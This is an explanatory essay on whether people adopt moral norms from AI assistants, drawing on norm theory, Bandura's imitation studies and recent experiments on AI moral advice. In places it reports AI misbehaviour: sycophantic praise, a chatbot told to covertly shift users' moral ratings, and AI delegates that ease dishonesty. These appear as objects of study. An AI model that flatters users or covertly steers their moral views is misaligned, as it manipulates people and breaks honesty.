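# Do People Learn Moral Norms from How AI Assistants Behave?

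## Social norms and the ways people learn them

Social norms are the informal rules that govern behaviour in groups and societies, such as the rule that diners tip the waiter or that a professional tells a client about a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) compares them to a grammar, because they determine what is acceptable in a group and nobody designed them. The same encyclopedia's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) notes that children identify, adopt and enforce their community's norms from an early age.

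For most of history, people learned norms only from other people and from the books and broadcasts that people made. AI assistants, conversational AI systems that answer requests or act for a user, now do many of the things people learn norms from, such as giving advice, refusing requests, and admitting or playing down errors. Experiments are needed to find out whether users adopt norms from this behavior, and they make sense only with a clear idea of what a norm is and how to tell whether someone has acquired one.

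### One mistake, three beliefs

Suppose a bookkeeper discovers that she put a wrong figure in a report her firm sent to a client last week. Nobody else has noticed. She can tell the client, or she can correct it next month and say nothing.

Whether the bookkeeper keeps quiet may depend on what she thinks her colleagues do in such cases. A belief about what most people in a group do is a descriptive norm. Her choice may also depend on what she thinks her colleagues would say if they found out. A belief about what people in a group approve or disapprove of is an injunctive norm. If she believes keeping quiet is wrong regardless of what her colleagues do or think, that is a moral judgment. Her colleagues are her reference group, the people whose behaviour and approval matter to someone deciding whether to follow a norm. Bookkeepers in another country are outside that group, so they could all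 be honest without affecting her decision.

The three beliefs can conflict. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) describes a survey from the early 1970s in which every landlord interviewed in Oregon was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when people privately agree but each supposes that the others think differently. When the beliefs conflict, people often act on the one about other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Warner and DeFleur from 1969 in which discriminatory behaviour depended mainly on what people believed society told them to do, and less on what they personally thought right. An assistant could therefore change how the bookkeeper acts without changing her moral judgment, or change her moral judgment with no effect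 on the client.

Bicchieri builds her definition of a social norm on beliefs about others. A behavioural rule R is a social norm in a population P, for situations of type S, if enough members of P meet two conditions:

1. They know that R exists and that it applies to situations of type S.
2. They prefer to conform to R in those situations, on condition that they believe enough others conform (empirical expectations) and believe enough others expect them to conform, perhaps with sanctions in reserve (normative expectations).

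The two kinds of expectation correspond roughly to descriptive and injunctive norms. The most important part of the definition is that the preference is conditional. The bookkeeper is following a social norm if she would own up only because her colleagues do and think she should, but a moral rule if she would own up even in an office full of cheats. Brushing one's teeth, Bicchieri's example, is neither, since people do it whether or not they expect their neighbours to.

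She uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to show how such a preference changes a conflict of interest. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation pays 3 to each and mutual defection pays 1 to each, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. A player who cares only about the money defects whatever the other does. A norm follower ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, defecting against a cooperator third, and cooperating with a defector last. The norm follower's best reply is therefore to do whatever the other player does. This turns the dilemma into a coordination game with two stable outcomes, and the norm follower aims for one or the other depending on what she expects the other player to do.

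So news about other people can change what people do without changing their values. This raises a difficulty for the idea that assistants teach norms, because an assistant does not belong to the bookkeeper's office or to any other group she is waiting to see follow the norm. When it admits an error, it does not show her that bookkeepers admit errors. Its conduct can change her expectations only if she takes it as evidence about people, for instance that the humans whose writing it learned from tend to behave that way, or that the company behind it knows what the public approves of.

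### Paying people to report a norm

Beliefs about norms are hard to measure. If researchers simply ask what others approve of, respondents may lean towards their own opinions, and they have no incentive to guess well. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, the economists Krupka and Weber (2013) address this by paying people to match each other's answers. They describe a situation and the actions open to someone in it, and ask a group of people to rate each action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They then pick one action at random and pay a bonus, 5 or 10 dollars depending on the site, to everyone whose rating matched the most common rating in the session. Respondents therefore do best by guessing what everyone else will guess, whatever their own opinion, and a shared norm is the obvious basis for that guess. Krupka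 and Weber left out a neutral middle option because it would have given people something else to agree on.

Krupka and Weber tried the method on the dictator game, in which one person decides alone how to divide money with an anonymous other. In the standard version, the dictator starts with 10 dollars and the other person with nothing. In a "bully" version, both start with 5 dollars and the dictator can give or take, so the possible final divisions are the same. They asked 199 people to rate the actions, 107 for the standard version and 92 for the bully version, and converted the answers into scores between −1 and 1.

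| Final division (dictator, other) | Mean rating, standard version | Mean rating, bully version |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Taking looked worse than failing to give, even where everyone ended up with the same money. Krupka and Weber then had 106 other people play as dictators with real banknotes. They assumed that the utility of an action *a* is

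u(a) = βπ(a) + γN(a),

where π(a) is the money the dictator keeps, N(a) is the mean appropriateness rating, and β and γ are the weights people put on each. Since every option more selfish than the even split had lost standing in the bully version, more dictators should choose the even split there. They did. Leaving aside the few who gave away more than half, 18 of 49 dictators (37 percent) settled on it in the bully version, against 8 of 48 (17 percent) in the standard one. The estimated weights put a price on propriety: $5.66 to do something very appropriate in place of something very inappropriate. (The price is 2γ/β, because N runs over two units.)

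When Krupka and Weber applied the same calculation to older data sets, they got $5.68 in one and $2.67 in another, so they are a little generous in calling this price fairly constant across experiments. Still, ratings from one group helped explain what quite different people did with money, which most questionnaires don't do. Who does the rating also seems to matter little. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) found that the elicited norms were stable across dictators, recipients and disinterested third parties.

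The matching game is useful for research on assistants because it can detect a shift in an injunctive norm even if people's own moral judgments don't change. But it rewards participants for using any common reference point. If they have all just spent a week with the same assistant, their ratings could converge on its opinions even if none of them has changed their mind about what other people approve of. Researchers could address this by paying participants to match the answers of people who never used the assistant.

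### Learning by watching

People learn much of what they know about norms by watching others, a process psychologists call observational learning. Albert Bandura's *Social Cognitive Theory of Mass Communication* (2001) divides it into four parts, the first three of which are attention, retention and reproduction. For example, a bookkeeper must first notice that a senior colleague rang a client to admit a mistake. On Bandura's account, she then retains what she saw as a rule rather than an exact recording, perhaps "ring them before they ring you". Finally, she reproduces the behaviour by applying the rule herself, adapting it to a different client and a worse mistake.

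Motivation, the last part, determines whether the bookkeeper does any of this. People learn a great deal that they never act on. Whether they act depends on the rewards they expect, what happened to the person they watched, and whether they would approve of themselves afterwards. The bookkeeper is more likely to be candid if candour earned her colleague thanks, and less likely if it lost the colleague the account. Bandura adds that people do not revise their moral standards from week to week, and that those without firm standards adapt most readily to the situation. If so, briefly using an assistant should change a person's expectations of others sooner than her moral judgments.

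The classic demonstration comes from a nursery school. Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961), in *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models*, worked with 36 boys and 36 girls between three and almost six years old. They first had each child's usual aggressiveness rated, then grouped the children into matched triplets and assigned them at random, so that 24 children watched an aggressive adult, 24 watched a quiet adult and 24 watched nobody. (Psychologists call the adult in this role a "model"; "demonstrator" avoids confusion with AI models.)

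Each child in the first two groups sat in one corner making pictures while the adult demonstrator played in the opposite corner for ten minutes. The quiet adult assembled a construction toy. The aggressive adult did the same for about a minute, then attacked a five-foot inflated Bobo doll in deliberately unusual ways: sitting on it and punching its nose, hitting its head with a mallet, throwing it in the air and kicking it round the room, with cries such as "Pow". Nobody told the child to watch. The experimenter then led the child away from the main nursery building, let the child play with some very attractive toys, and took them back after a couple of minutes to cause some irritation. The next room held a smaller Bobo doll, a mallet and plenty of toys for peaceful play, and the demonstrator was not there. Observers behind a one-way mirror scored the child's play for 20 minutes.

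Children who had watched the aggressive adult copied the odd acts and the phrases, while about 70 percent of the other children copied none of them. According to Lumen Learning's *Other Types of Learning*, boys copied an average of 25.8 physical acts after watching an aggressive man and 12.4 after watching an aggressive woman, while girls copied 7.2 and 5.5. About a third of the children who had watched the aggressive adult also repeated the adult's harmless remarks, which no child in the other groups did. Children also picked up calm behavior. Girls who had watched the quiet adult struck things other than the doll with the mallet 0.5 times on average, compared with 13.1 times among girls who had watched no adult.

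The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than its fame suggests. Bandura and colleagues found no effect on how often children punched the doll in the ordinary way or played with toy guns. There were only six children in each combination of child's sex and adult's sex. The man who scored the sessions had also played the male demonstrator, and he could usually tell from a child's behavior which group the child had been in. The children also attacked a doll rather than a person. The experiment shows that children can learn new acts from a short, unprompted demonstration and repeat them in a different room, but it is much weaker evidence about how children come to treat one another.

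In a later experiment, published in 1965 and described in UTEP's *Albert Bandura*, Bandura separated learning from performing. Children saw the demonstrator rewarded for the attack, punished for it, or neither. Those who saw the punishment copied less. But when the experimenters offered stickers and juice for every act the children could reproduce, the difference disappeared. All three groups had learned equally well, and the children who saw the punishment had been holding back. Researchers who see no imitation of an assistant should therefore consider that users may have learned from it but not yet had a reason to apply what they learned.

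Another of Bandura's experiments included a demonstrator who was not quite human. The sample was 48 boys and 48 girls, according to Themantic Education. Bandura's *Learning through modeling* reports that some children watched live adults attack the doll, some watched the same adults on film, and some watched an adult dressed as a cartoon cat attack it on a television screen. The children learned the distinctive acts as well from film as from live adults. They copied the cat less, but their total aggression rose just as much after watching it, so the cat taught specific acts less effectively but weakened inhibitions equally. If assistants resemble the cat, studies that look only for exact copying will miss how assistants make a kind of conduct seem permissible. The comparison is loose, because these were small children and the cat walked and hit like a person.

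People learn most readily from those they see as similar to themselves, successful or admirable, according to Macmillan's *Learning by Observation*, a textbook chapter. Bouton and Lang, in *1960s*, a chapter on Bandura's theory, add that demonstrators typically have higher status or authority than the observer, as parents, teachers and police officers do. An assistant is unlike the bookkeeper in that it has no career to lose and no colleagues to face. But it may seem successful to her, since she watches it finish in seconds work that takes her an afternoon. It is harder to tell whether that could make it an exemplar, a demonstrator whom people admire and whose conduct they take as a standard, than whether people occasionally copy it.

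### Four routes from an assistant to a user

Give the bookkeeper an assistant, then, and there are four ways in which it might affect her norms.

She might ask the assistant what to do about the wrong figure. Its advice can affect all three of her beliefs at once, since it may tell her what is right, what clients expect and what other firms do. She may weigh its reasons and find them good, or she may show deference, which means adopting a view because a source states it rather than because its reasons are convincing. The two are hard to distinguish at the time. The difference should show later, when she meets a slightly different case and has to rely on either the reasons or the verdict alone.

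People can learn from an assistant's example without asking it about ethics. Suppose an assistant adds up a column wrongly while helping an employee at a firm. It might tell her and correct the mistake, or say nothing until she finds it herself. Either way, she sees an example of how to handle an error. Bandura's account of motivation suggests that she might not follow the example even if the assistant is honest. She has seen it admit a mistake without any consequences that she could see, but admitting her own could lose the firm a client.

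Now she asks for an email that corrects the figure without mentioning the mistake. The assistant may write it, refuse, or write it and add a warning. It may also praise her discretion. Its reaction hints at approval or disapproval, which makes reaction the most direct way to learn an injunctive norm. The hint can mislead her, because a refusal may reflect a company's legal caution more than any widely held view, and praise may be sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or praise users more than the facts or good judgment support.

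A user can also pick up norms through practised habit, from what she herself does. If she spends her days giving the assistant clipped orders and blaming it for her own slips, she is practising that way of treating others. Bicchieri stresses that people mostly follow norms without deliberating. They match the present situation to ones they remember and apply the default rule that goes with them. Typing to an assistant is a good deal like typing to a colleague, so a default from one could come to mind in the other. Norm leakage is the proposed carry-over of curt, one-sided habits from talk with AI into talk with people. It doesn't require the assistant to advise or demonstrate anything, only to keep responding without objecting to how she treats it.

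The routes overlap in practice, since a refusal that comes with reasons is also advice. It is still important to separate them in experiments, because what a developer would change about an assistant depends on which route people learn norms through.

*Bad machines corrupt good morals* (2021), a review by Nils Köbis, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, uses a different classification, with four roles in which AI might lead people to break ethical rules. A role model displays bad conduct that people may imitate, an advisor recommends it, a partner joins in, and a delegate carries it out on someone's behalf. The first two roles match example and advice. As a partner or delegate, the machine mainly helps people to do what they were already inclined to do, and spares them some of the guilt. A shop owner who tells pricing software to maximise profit and does not ask how may end up colluding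 with competitors, but he has not learned a norm from the software. Even so, both roles overlap slightly with the remaining routes. A delegate that agrees to write the evasive email has reacted to the request, and a user who has AI write every awkward admission is forming a habit.

Köbis and his co-authors thought AI was more dangerous as a partner or delegate than as a role model or advisor. Machine role models worried them least. The evidence on whether adults conform to machines was mixed, on balance suggested that they don't, and came only from tasks without moral content, though children conformed more. In the one large experiment on advice they could cite, AI advice corrupted people about as much as human advice did. Partners and delegates offer opacity, anonymity and distance from the victim, which let people profit from wrongdoing and still think well of themselves. They singled out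 delegation as combining most of the conditions that encourage unethical behaviour, and acknowledged that their case about partners was largely speculation. Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Nature* that delegating to AI can increase dishonest behaviour.

The ranking deserves some caution today because it dates from 2021, when the familiar assistants were Siri and Alexa and, according to the review, nobody had yet documented a machine giving unethical advice. An assistant that will discuss the bookkeeper's predicament for half an hour is a different kind of advisor. The review also covers only corruption, though users might just as easily learn good norms as bad ones. Its argument about scale has held up better. An influence too weak to worry about in a single conversation can matter when the same system talks to a great many people. Bandura had made a similar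 observation about television, where one person demonstrating a behavior can pass it on to many viewers at once.

### When a change counts as norm uptake

Norm uptake is a lasting change in someone's norm beliefs, or in their conduct towards other people, caused by an assistant's behaviour. A change of moral judgment alone does not qualify, although it may lead to one that does. A finding therefore has to pass at least one of the tests for belief and conduct, and both of the tests for duration and cause.

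A user who watches an assistant admit its errors may learn only how that assistant behaves. To have learned a norm, she must also change her beliefs about other people, so that she now thinks more bookkeepers admit their errors, or more of them would disapprove of keeping quiet. Krupka and Weber's matching game can detect the second change, provided that she has to match the answers of people outside the experiment.

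Conduct can change without any such belief, so it should be measured separately, by how users treat third parties. A user who grows more polite to the assistant may only be learning how to get good answers from it. Carry-over is the effect of dealing with a machine on how someone later treats people who were not involved. A dictator game with a stranger after the session would give a limited measure of it. Observing how the user treats the client with the wrong figure would be a better measure, but much harder to arrange.

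An acquired norm has to last longer than a few hours. Bandura and colleagues tested children within minutes of the demonstration, and an effect measured that soon could be a mood or a passing association. A convincing study has to test people again days or weeks later, ideally in a setting that does not remind them of the assistant.

Finally, the change has to depend on what the assistant did, not just on its being a machine. Köbis and his co-authors note that people respond less emotionally to machines than to other people, and dealing with a machine may change how people behave afterwards, however it acts. Comparing an assistant with a human adviser would not separate these two explanations, so an experiment needs to compare two versions of the same assistant that differ only in whether they admit or hide their errors. The nursery-school experiment had this structure. It randomly assigned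 some children to watch an adult build with a toy set and others to watch an adult attack the doll, so the difference in their play afterwards came from what the adult had done.

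## Moral advice that changes users' judgments

The bookkeeper who asks an assistant what to do about the wrong figure is asking for advice, which here means a recommendation about how to act, with or without reasons. Advice is the easiest of the four routes to study. Researchers give people a moral problem, show them an assistant's recommendation, and check whether their answers change. They have changed in almost every experiment so far, but it is harder to determine why, and even harder to determine how long the change lasts.

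The bookkeeper may follow the advice because its reasons convince her or because she defers to the assistant. Landes, Francis and Everett point out in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026) that the two often mix, and that deference is often sensible. For example, hardly anyone who believes what physicists say about exotic states of matter has checked it. Many philosophers still think deference is a poor way to form moral beliefs. Someone who thinks eating meat is wrong only because her priest says so may be right, but she doesn't know why it is wrong, so she can't work out whether eating eggs is wrong too.

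### Contradictory advice about trolleys

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an early experiment. When asked whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, the ChatGPT of the time sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers gave each of 767 people one of these answers as advice on trolley dilemmas, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one, for instance by pushing a stranger off a bridge into its path. Participants' judgments leaned towards the answer they read, yet 80 percent said the advice had not influenced them.

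Krügel and his co-authors concluded that users underestimate ChatGPT's influence. The 80 percent figure would not prove that on its own, because if advice changed the judgment of one person in five, the other four would be right that it hadn't changed theirs. More strikingly, the advice changed people's judgments even though it reflected no stable view. The experiment is a limited guide to today's assistants because participants read a fixed text from a chatbot several generations old, about a choice that almost nobody ever faces.

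The same three researchers then tested whether the chatbot's advice influenced people because of its arguments. They preregistered the experiment (they committed to a plan before collecting data), circulated it as *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) and published it as *Justification optional* (2026). In it, 1,269 people considered one sacrificial dilemma. Some saw only a recommendation from ChatGPT, while others also saw a short justification. People accepted the recommendation as readily without a justification as with one, and the same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral advisor.

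*Justification optional* attributes this to the discomfort of a dilemma, which advice offers an easy way to escape. On this view, people already had that weakness, and chatbots make the escape available at any hour and on any subject. If so, users may take little away from the advice, because a person who wanted to stop agonising has no reason to remember a principle once she has an answer.

### A laptop promised to an uncle

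Landes and colleagues studied the question using problems that people might really type into an assistant. In each problem, self-interest conflicts with consideration for someone else. In one, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then discovers it would sell for $300 online. Others involve a used car, a parking accident, and a friend's birthday party that clashes with a concert.

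In Study 1, 189 people in the UK read six such dilemmas, each followed by four sentences of advice. Each participant received either only altruistic advice or only egoistic advice. The altruistic advice on the laptop was that keeping the promise would build trust, and that the uncle's gratitude would bring more joy than the money. The egoistic advice was that an extra $100 could pay for future upgrades and that the uncle would probably understand. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from "Frederick Shields", who had a PhD in philosophy. Participants then used a slider to show what should be done, scored from −50 for the egoistic option to 50 for the altruistic one.

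People who read egoistic advice answered about 13 points closer to the egoistic end than those who read altruistic advice. Whether the advice was labeled as coming from a philosopher or an AI made no detectable difference to this, although participants rated the philosopher as somewhat more reliable (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100). They rated the quality of the egoistic advice at 39 out of 100 and the altruistic advice at 79. Because every participant received advice, Study 1 cannot show whether the egoistic advice moved answers toward egoism, the altruistic advice moved them toward altruism, or both.

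Study 2 dealt with that by asking 490 new participants for their judgment before and after the advice. After their first judgment, they tried out "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to be either very useful or useless while looking useful. The useless version told one participant, whose teammates were not doing their share of the work, to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants then returned to the laptop or used-car scenario, now with advice from Study 1 that was attributed to AdviceAI.

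In Study 3, another 663 people used only the competent AdviceAI and received only egoistic recommendations. One group got the good reasons from the earlier studies. A second got a blunt recommendation to sell for more money, padded to the same length with a neutral restatement of the dilemma. A third got absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated at $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price.

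The estimates that Landes and colleagues publish imply roughly these average movements, where a plus sign means towards the altruistic end of the 100-point scale:

| Study | Advice participants received | Movement in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Altruistic, from an assistant that had been useful | +6 |
| 2 | Altruistic, from an assistant that had been useless | +11 |
| 2 | Egoistic, from an assistant that had been useful | −18 |
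| 2 | Egoistic, from an assistant that had been useless | −18 |
| 3 | Egoistic, with good reasons | −10 |
| 3 | Egoistic, with no reasons | −7 |
| 3 | Egoistic, with absurd reasons | +7 |

Participants who had encountered the useless version of AdviceAI rated it as much less trustworthy and said they were less willing to follow it. Its advice on the dilemma still influenced their judgments just as much as it influenced other participants'.

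Landes and colleagues report a mean change of 18.5 points in Study 2. This figure counts movement in either direction, so someone who moved ten points away from the advice adds ten to the total. Net movement towards the advice was closer to 13 points. The researchers had also picked the two dilemmas on which AI-labelled advice had worked best in Study 1, where it had a detectable effect on only three of the six. That was a reasonable choice for testing how persuasion works, but the average effect across everyday dilemmas is probably smaller. When the researchers reused the same egoistic advice in Study 3, it moved people about 10 points, down from 18.

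Egoistic advice moved people further than altruistic advice, perhaps because they had more room to move in that direction. Participants in Study 3, which used the same dilemmas, started at an average of about 25, well on the uncle's side. That left 25 points of room to become more altruistic and 75 to become less so. It also meant that altruistic advice told most people what they already thought. Altruistic advice in Study 2 covered between a quarter and a half of the available distance, and egoistic advice covered just under a quarter. Even after reading the case against the uncle, the average participant still sided with him. Part of the explanation could still be that assistants are better at corrupting people than at improving them, since egoistic advice may give people permission to do something they were already tempted to do. Researchers could test this with dilemmas on which opinion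 splits evenly.

### How much do the reasons matter?

Advice with good reasons was not detectably more persuasive than advice with none, and advice with absurd reasons backfired. Landes and colleagues conclude that people deferred to the advice case by case, as long as nothing in the text looked wrong. They call this rule of thumb "seems good enough" and compare it to glancing over a computer-written email before sending it.

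This goes slightly further than the data support. The study can't distinguish between movements of 10 and 7 points, so good reasons may still add something. The laptop dilemma is also an odd choice for testing the effect of reasons, because the only real reason to sell online is the extra $100, and the version without reasons mentioned both prices. Some participants may have changed their minds because they thought again about the money, even though AdviceAI did not present it as a reason. A stricter test would use a recommendation whose justification participants could not easily think of themselves.

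It is also strange for people to defer to advice regardless of who gives it, since they normally defer to a doctor because she is a doctor. In these experiments, a philosopher, ChatGPT and an enthusiast for interpretive dance all influenced people about equally. Landes and colleagues reply that people can respond to the advice and ignore the advisor, so a fluent, sensible-looking paragraph is enough to make them defer. The results would also fit the idea that people use advice to escape discomfort. Under either explanation, a developer could not count on users to discount advice from an assistant that had advised them badly before.

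Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, reached a different conclusion about the effect of giving reasons. At the neuroscience laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, they gave 165 people 18 trolley-type dilemmas. On 12 of the dilemmas, before giving their own answer, participants heard one that most people would reject. One group heard it from six other people on a video call, all of whom worked for the researchers. Two other groups heard it from what they thought was an AI, though a research assistant was playing recordings in a robotic voice. The AI gave one of these groups only its answer, and gave the other a sentence or two of moral philosophy as well. A control group answered without hearing anyone else's answer.

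The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the six humans did, while the AI that gave bare answers influenced them significantly less. The measure behind these results is hard to interpret. Venerina and colleagues counted people as conforming when their answers were close to a set of predicted ones, but they also say that the predictions came from the control group, which heard no advice. Closeness to those predictions ought to be a sign of independence.

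If the result holds, interviews after the experiment suggest why bare answers failed. Participants who heard them tended to decide that the AI was under-trained. A run of repugnant verdicts with no explanation looks like a malfunction, as the squirrels did, and reasons may have made the verdicts seem deliberate. With the laptop, both options are respectable, so a bare recommendation gives no reason to suspect a malfunction. This explanation doesn't fit every result, since Krügel and his co-authors found that bare advice also worked on a sacrificial dilemma, though their participants saw only one dilemma.

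### Distrusted and followed anyway

People say they don't want moral advice from machines. Landes and colleagues cite 2025 work by Myers and Everett in which people rated human moral advisors as more trustworthy than artificial ones even when both gave the same advice. According to its title, people also expect artificial advisors to be more utilitarian, meaning more inclined to judge acts by their total consequences, and distrust utilitarian advisors.

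Claessens, Bocian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures*, found the same distrust among 6,896 people in 12 countries, a far larger and more varied sample than the British one that judged the laptop. Participants generally trusted human advisors more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. They still adjusted their judgments towards the AI's advice, most of all when it was deontological, meaning that it appealed to rules and duties.

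In *What Should (A)I Do?*, a University of Regensburg dissertation, Wolff (2026) found no meaningful difference between human and AI advisors in any of four studies. In one study, participants saw advice from both at once. When the advisors disagreed, participants relied on what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, and did not favor either source by default. In another, many people changed their minds after hearing advice against a decision they had already committed to. Deontological advice on sacrificial dilemmas reliably shifted choices, while utilitarian advice had little effect. On everyday dilemmas, both altruistic and egoistic advice shifted choices.

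The weak effect of utilitarian advice is hard to explain by people's starting opinions alone. If advice moved people most where they had the most room to move, utilitarian advice should work well wherever opinion leans against sacrificing anyone. Wolff suggests that advice persuades better when it agrees with accepted norms. If so, assistants will strengthen a community's existing norms more easily than they replace them. The laptop results don't fully fit this suggestion, because advice to break a promise worked at least as well there as advice to keep it.

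People also seem less reluctant to consult an AI than their first answers suggest. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, showed 642 people dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column. Before seeing any advice, 72.6 percent preferred to get it from a human expert. Among those who read GPT-4's advice beside the columnist's, 53.2 percent favoured the human when both were labelled and 46.3 percent when neither was. The first drop partly reflects a change of question, from whom people would rather ask to which of two answers was more useful. The gap between the labelled and unlabelled versions is a cleaner measure of prejudice against AI, and it is only about seven points.

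People are no better at reporting influence after the fact. In Study 3 of Landes and colleagues, participants mostly said that the AI had not affected their answer, and they rejected the idea that its recommendation was itself a reason to change. Those who had read good reasons said they had rethought their answer more than those who had read none, but their answers hadn't moved detectably further. A developer who asked users whether an assistant shapes their morals would therefore learn mostly how users like to see themselves. Labeling advice as coming from an AI is also unlikely to protect anyone.

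### Three months with an advisor, two weeks after a chat

Almost all of these experiments measured judgments within minutes of the advice. Landes and colleagues think the effect they found may be fairly short-lived, because psychologists generally find that opinions last less well when people respond to superficial cues than when they think an issue through. But they also cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, with no significant recovery after two months. Those conversations were about facts, though, and involved much more argument than four sentences of advice about a laptop.

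Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied a longer relationship. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked on command exercises with an advisor, 41 with a humanoid robot and 21 with a person. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the soldiers would lead to about 6 million deaths in total, and sacrificing all the civilians to about 4 million. The advisor first recommended minimizing total deaths and, after the cadets had answered again, recommended minimizing civilian deaths.

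Thirty cadets changed their answer after the first recommendation. One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," but the share who changed was nearly the same for the robot (20 of 41) and the human (10 of 21). After the opposite recommendation, 28 of the 30 changed again, and 16 ended with their original answer. Tossell and colleagues describe the other 14 as having made a lasting change, but at most two of them can still have held the position they took after the first recommendation. The rest had moved to a new one. It is also unclear whether any cadet would have returned to their original answer without the second recommendation, since all of them heard it. Three months of familiarity may have made the robot easier to listen to, but its influence rarely outlasted the next recommendation.

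*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim about how long the changes last. In the study, 53 people, mostly students in Hong Kong, rated eight bad acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly and a judge taking a case in which the defendant is a friend. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed what had happened and tried to change the participant's rating without saying so. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether cats or dogs are better. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them rated the acts a third time about two weeks later.

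The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. Among the 47 people who returned, the ratings it pushed down fell on average from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the chat and to 6.81 two weeks later. Only 26 of them had given a rating low enough to push up, and those ratings rose on average from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of the control acts barely moved, from 5.58 to 5.38 among the 47.

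Something similar could happen without any persuasion. Suppose a student's settled view of the judge is a 7, but she clicks 8 because she has just read about a corruption case. If she is asked again, her rating will probably come down a little. Ratings selected for being high or low tend to move back toward the average the second time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The chatbot's rule selected ratings this way and pushed the high ones down and the low ones up, the direction they were already likely to drift. The control acts mixed high and low ratings, so their drifts would cancel and the average would stay flat near the middle.

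Teng and colleagues answer this in their supplement by splitting the control acts at 5 as well. Straight after the chat, ratings that the chatbot had pushed down fell more than high control ratings (p = 0.045), and those it had pushed up rose more than low control ratings (p = 0.008). The control ratings did not change significantly over those five minutes. This defends the immediate effect fairly well, though the evidence for leniency is only just significant.

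Their defence of the two-week effect is much weaker. Between the end of the session and the follow-up, high control ratings fell significantly while the persuaded ones held steady, so the gap that the chatbot had opened was closing. Teng and colleagues nonetheless take the steadiness as proof that persuasion lasted. They don't report the more useful comparison, which is the change from first rating to last for persuaded and control acts that started equally high. In the other direction, low control ratings drifted upwards and the difference from the persuaded ratings was not significant. Regression to the mean would also produce the strengthening that the paper claims over two weeks.

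A further problem is that participants didn't discuss any control acts. Thinking for five minutes about a nepotistic manager might make anyone's rating more moderate, whichever side the chatbot took, and this chatbot always argued for a more moderate rating unless the first rating was exactly 5. Tossing a coin for each act to decide which way the chatbot argues would solve both problems.

Participants also rated how severely each wrongdoer deserved punishment. Overall, these ratings shifted modestly in the chatbot's direction straight after the chat, but the shift was gone two weeks later. When the researchers analysed the two directions separately, the only effect they found was a rise at the follow-up among people the chatbot had pushed towards strictness. Teng and colleagues reasonably point out that they had instructed the chatbot to change views of immorality, not punishment, which is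 a separate response. Still, the punishment results matter here because readiness to punish is closer to how norms work in a group than a private rating of wrongness is. The researchers also infer that participants did not notice the persuasion, because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but asking them directly would have provided better evidence.

### From a judgment to a norm

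These experiments measured almost only moral judgments about single cases. The nearest thing to evidence about norms is a side result from Venerina and colleagues, whose participants answered each dilemma aloud and then again on a private form. In the group with six unanimous people on the call, 56 percent of spoken answers differed from the written ones. The figure was 2.6 percent in the group whose AI gave reasons and 0.8 percent in the group whose AI gave none, though few people in that last group had changed their judgments to begin with.

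The human majority made people conform in public while they still disagreed in private, as Bicchieri's account would predict. Six people giving the same answer are evidence of what others do and what they might think of someone who dissents. The AI posed no such threat of disapproval. One participant who heard its bare answers said, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." Where the AI did have influence, it seems to have changed people's own opinions but not their sense of what others expect. To learn a norm from advice, people would also have to go from "I now think this is acceptable" to "people around here accept it", and none of the experiments tested for this step.

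There is good evidence that moral advice from an assistant changes people's judgments. Landes and colleagues randomly gave people opposite recommendations from the same assistant, so the recommendation must account for the difference in their answers. The studies don't show whether the advice changes conduct, because participants did not face the dilemmas in real life. Only Teng and colleagues followed up with participants after two weeks, and their comparison leaves it unclear whether the effect lasts.

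Researchers could easily add the missing measurement of norm beliefs. After the advice about the laptop, they could use Krupka and Weber's matching game and pay participants to guess how people who had seen no advice rated selling to the online buyer. If egoistic advice raised those guesses, it would have changed what participants think others approve of. People often guess at others' opinions from their own, so changing their judgment might also change their norm belief. But Bicchieri's example of the Oregon landlords shows that people's own judgments can remain very different from what they think others approve of.

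## Copying a machine one has watched

An AI assistant might enter a payment twice, then tell the bookkeeper and correct the total, without recommending that she do anything. If she later calls the client about a wrong figure of her own, partly because she saw the assistant admit its mistake, she has learned by example.

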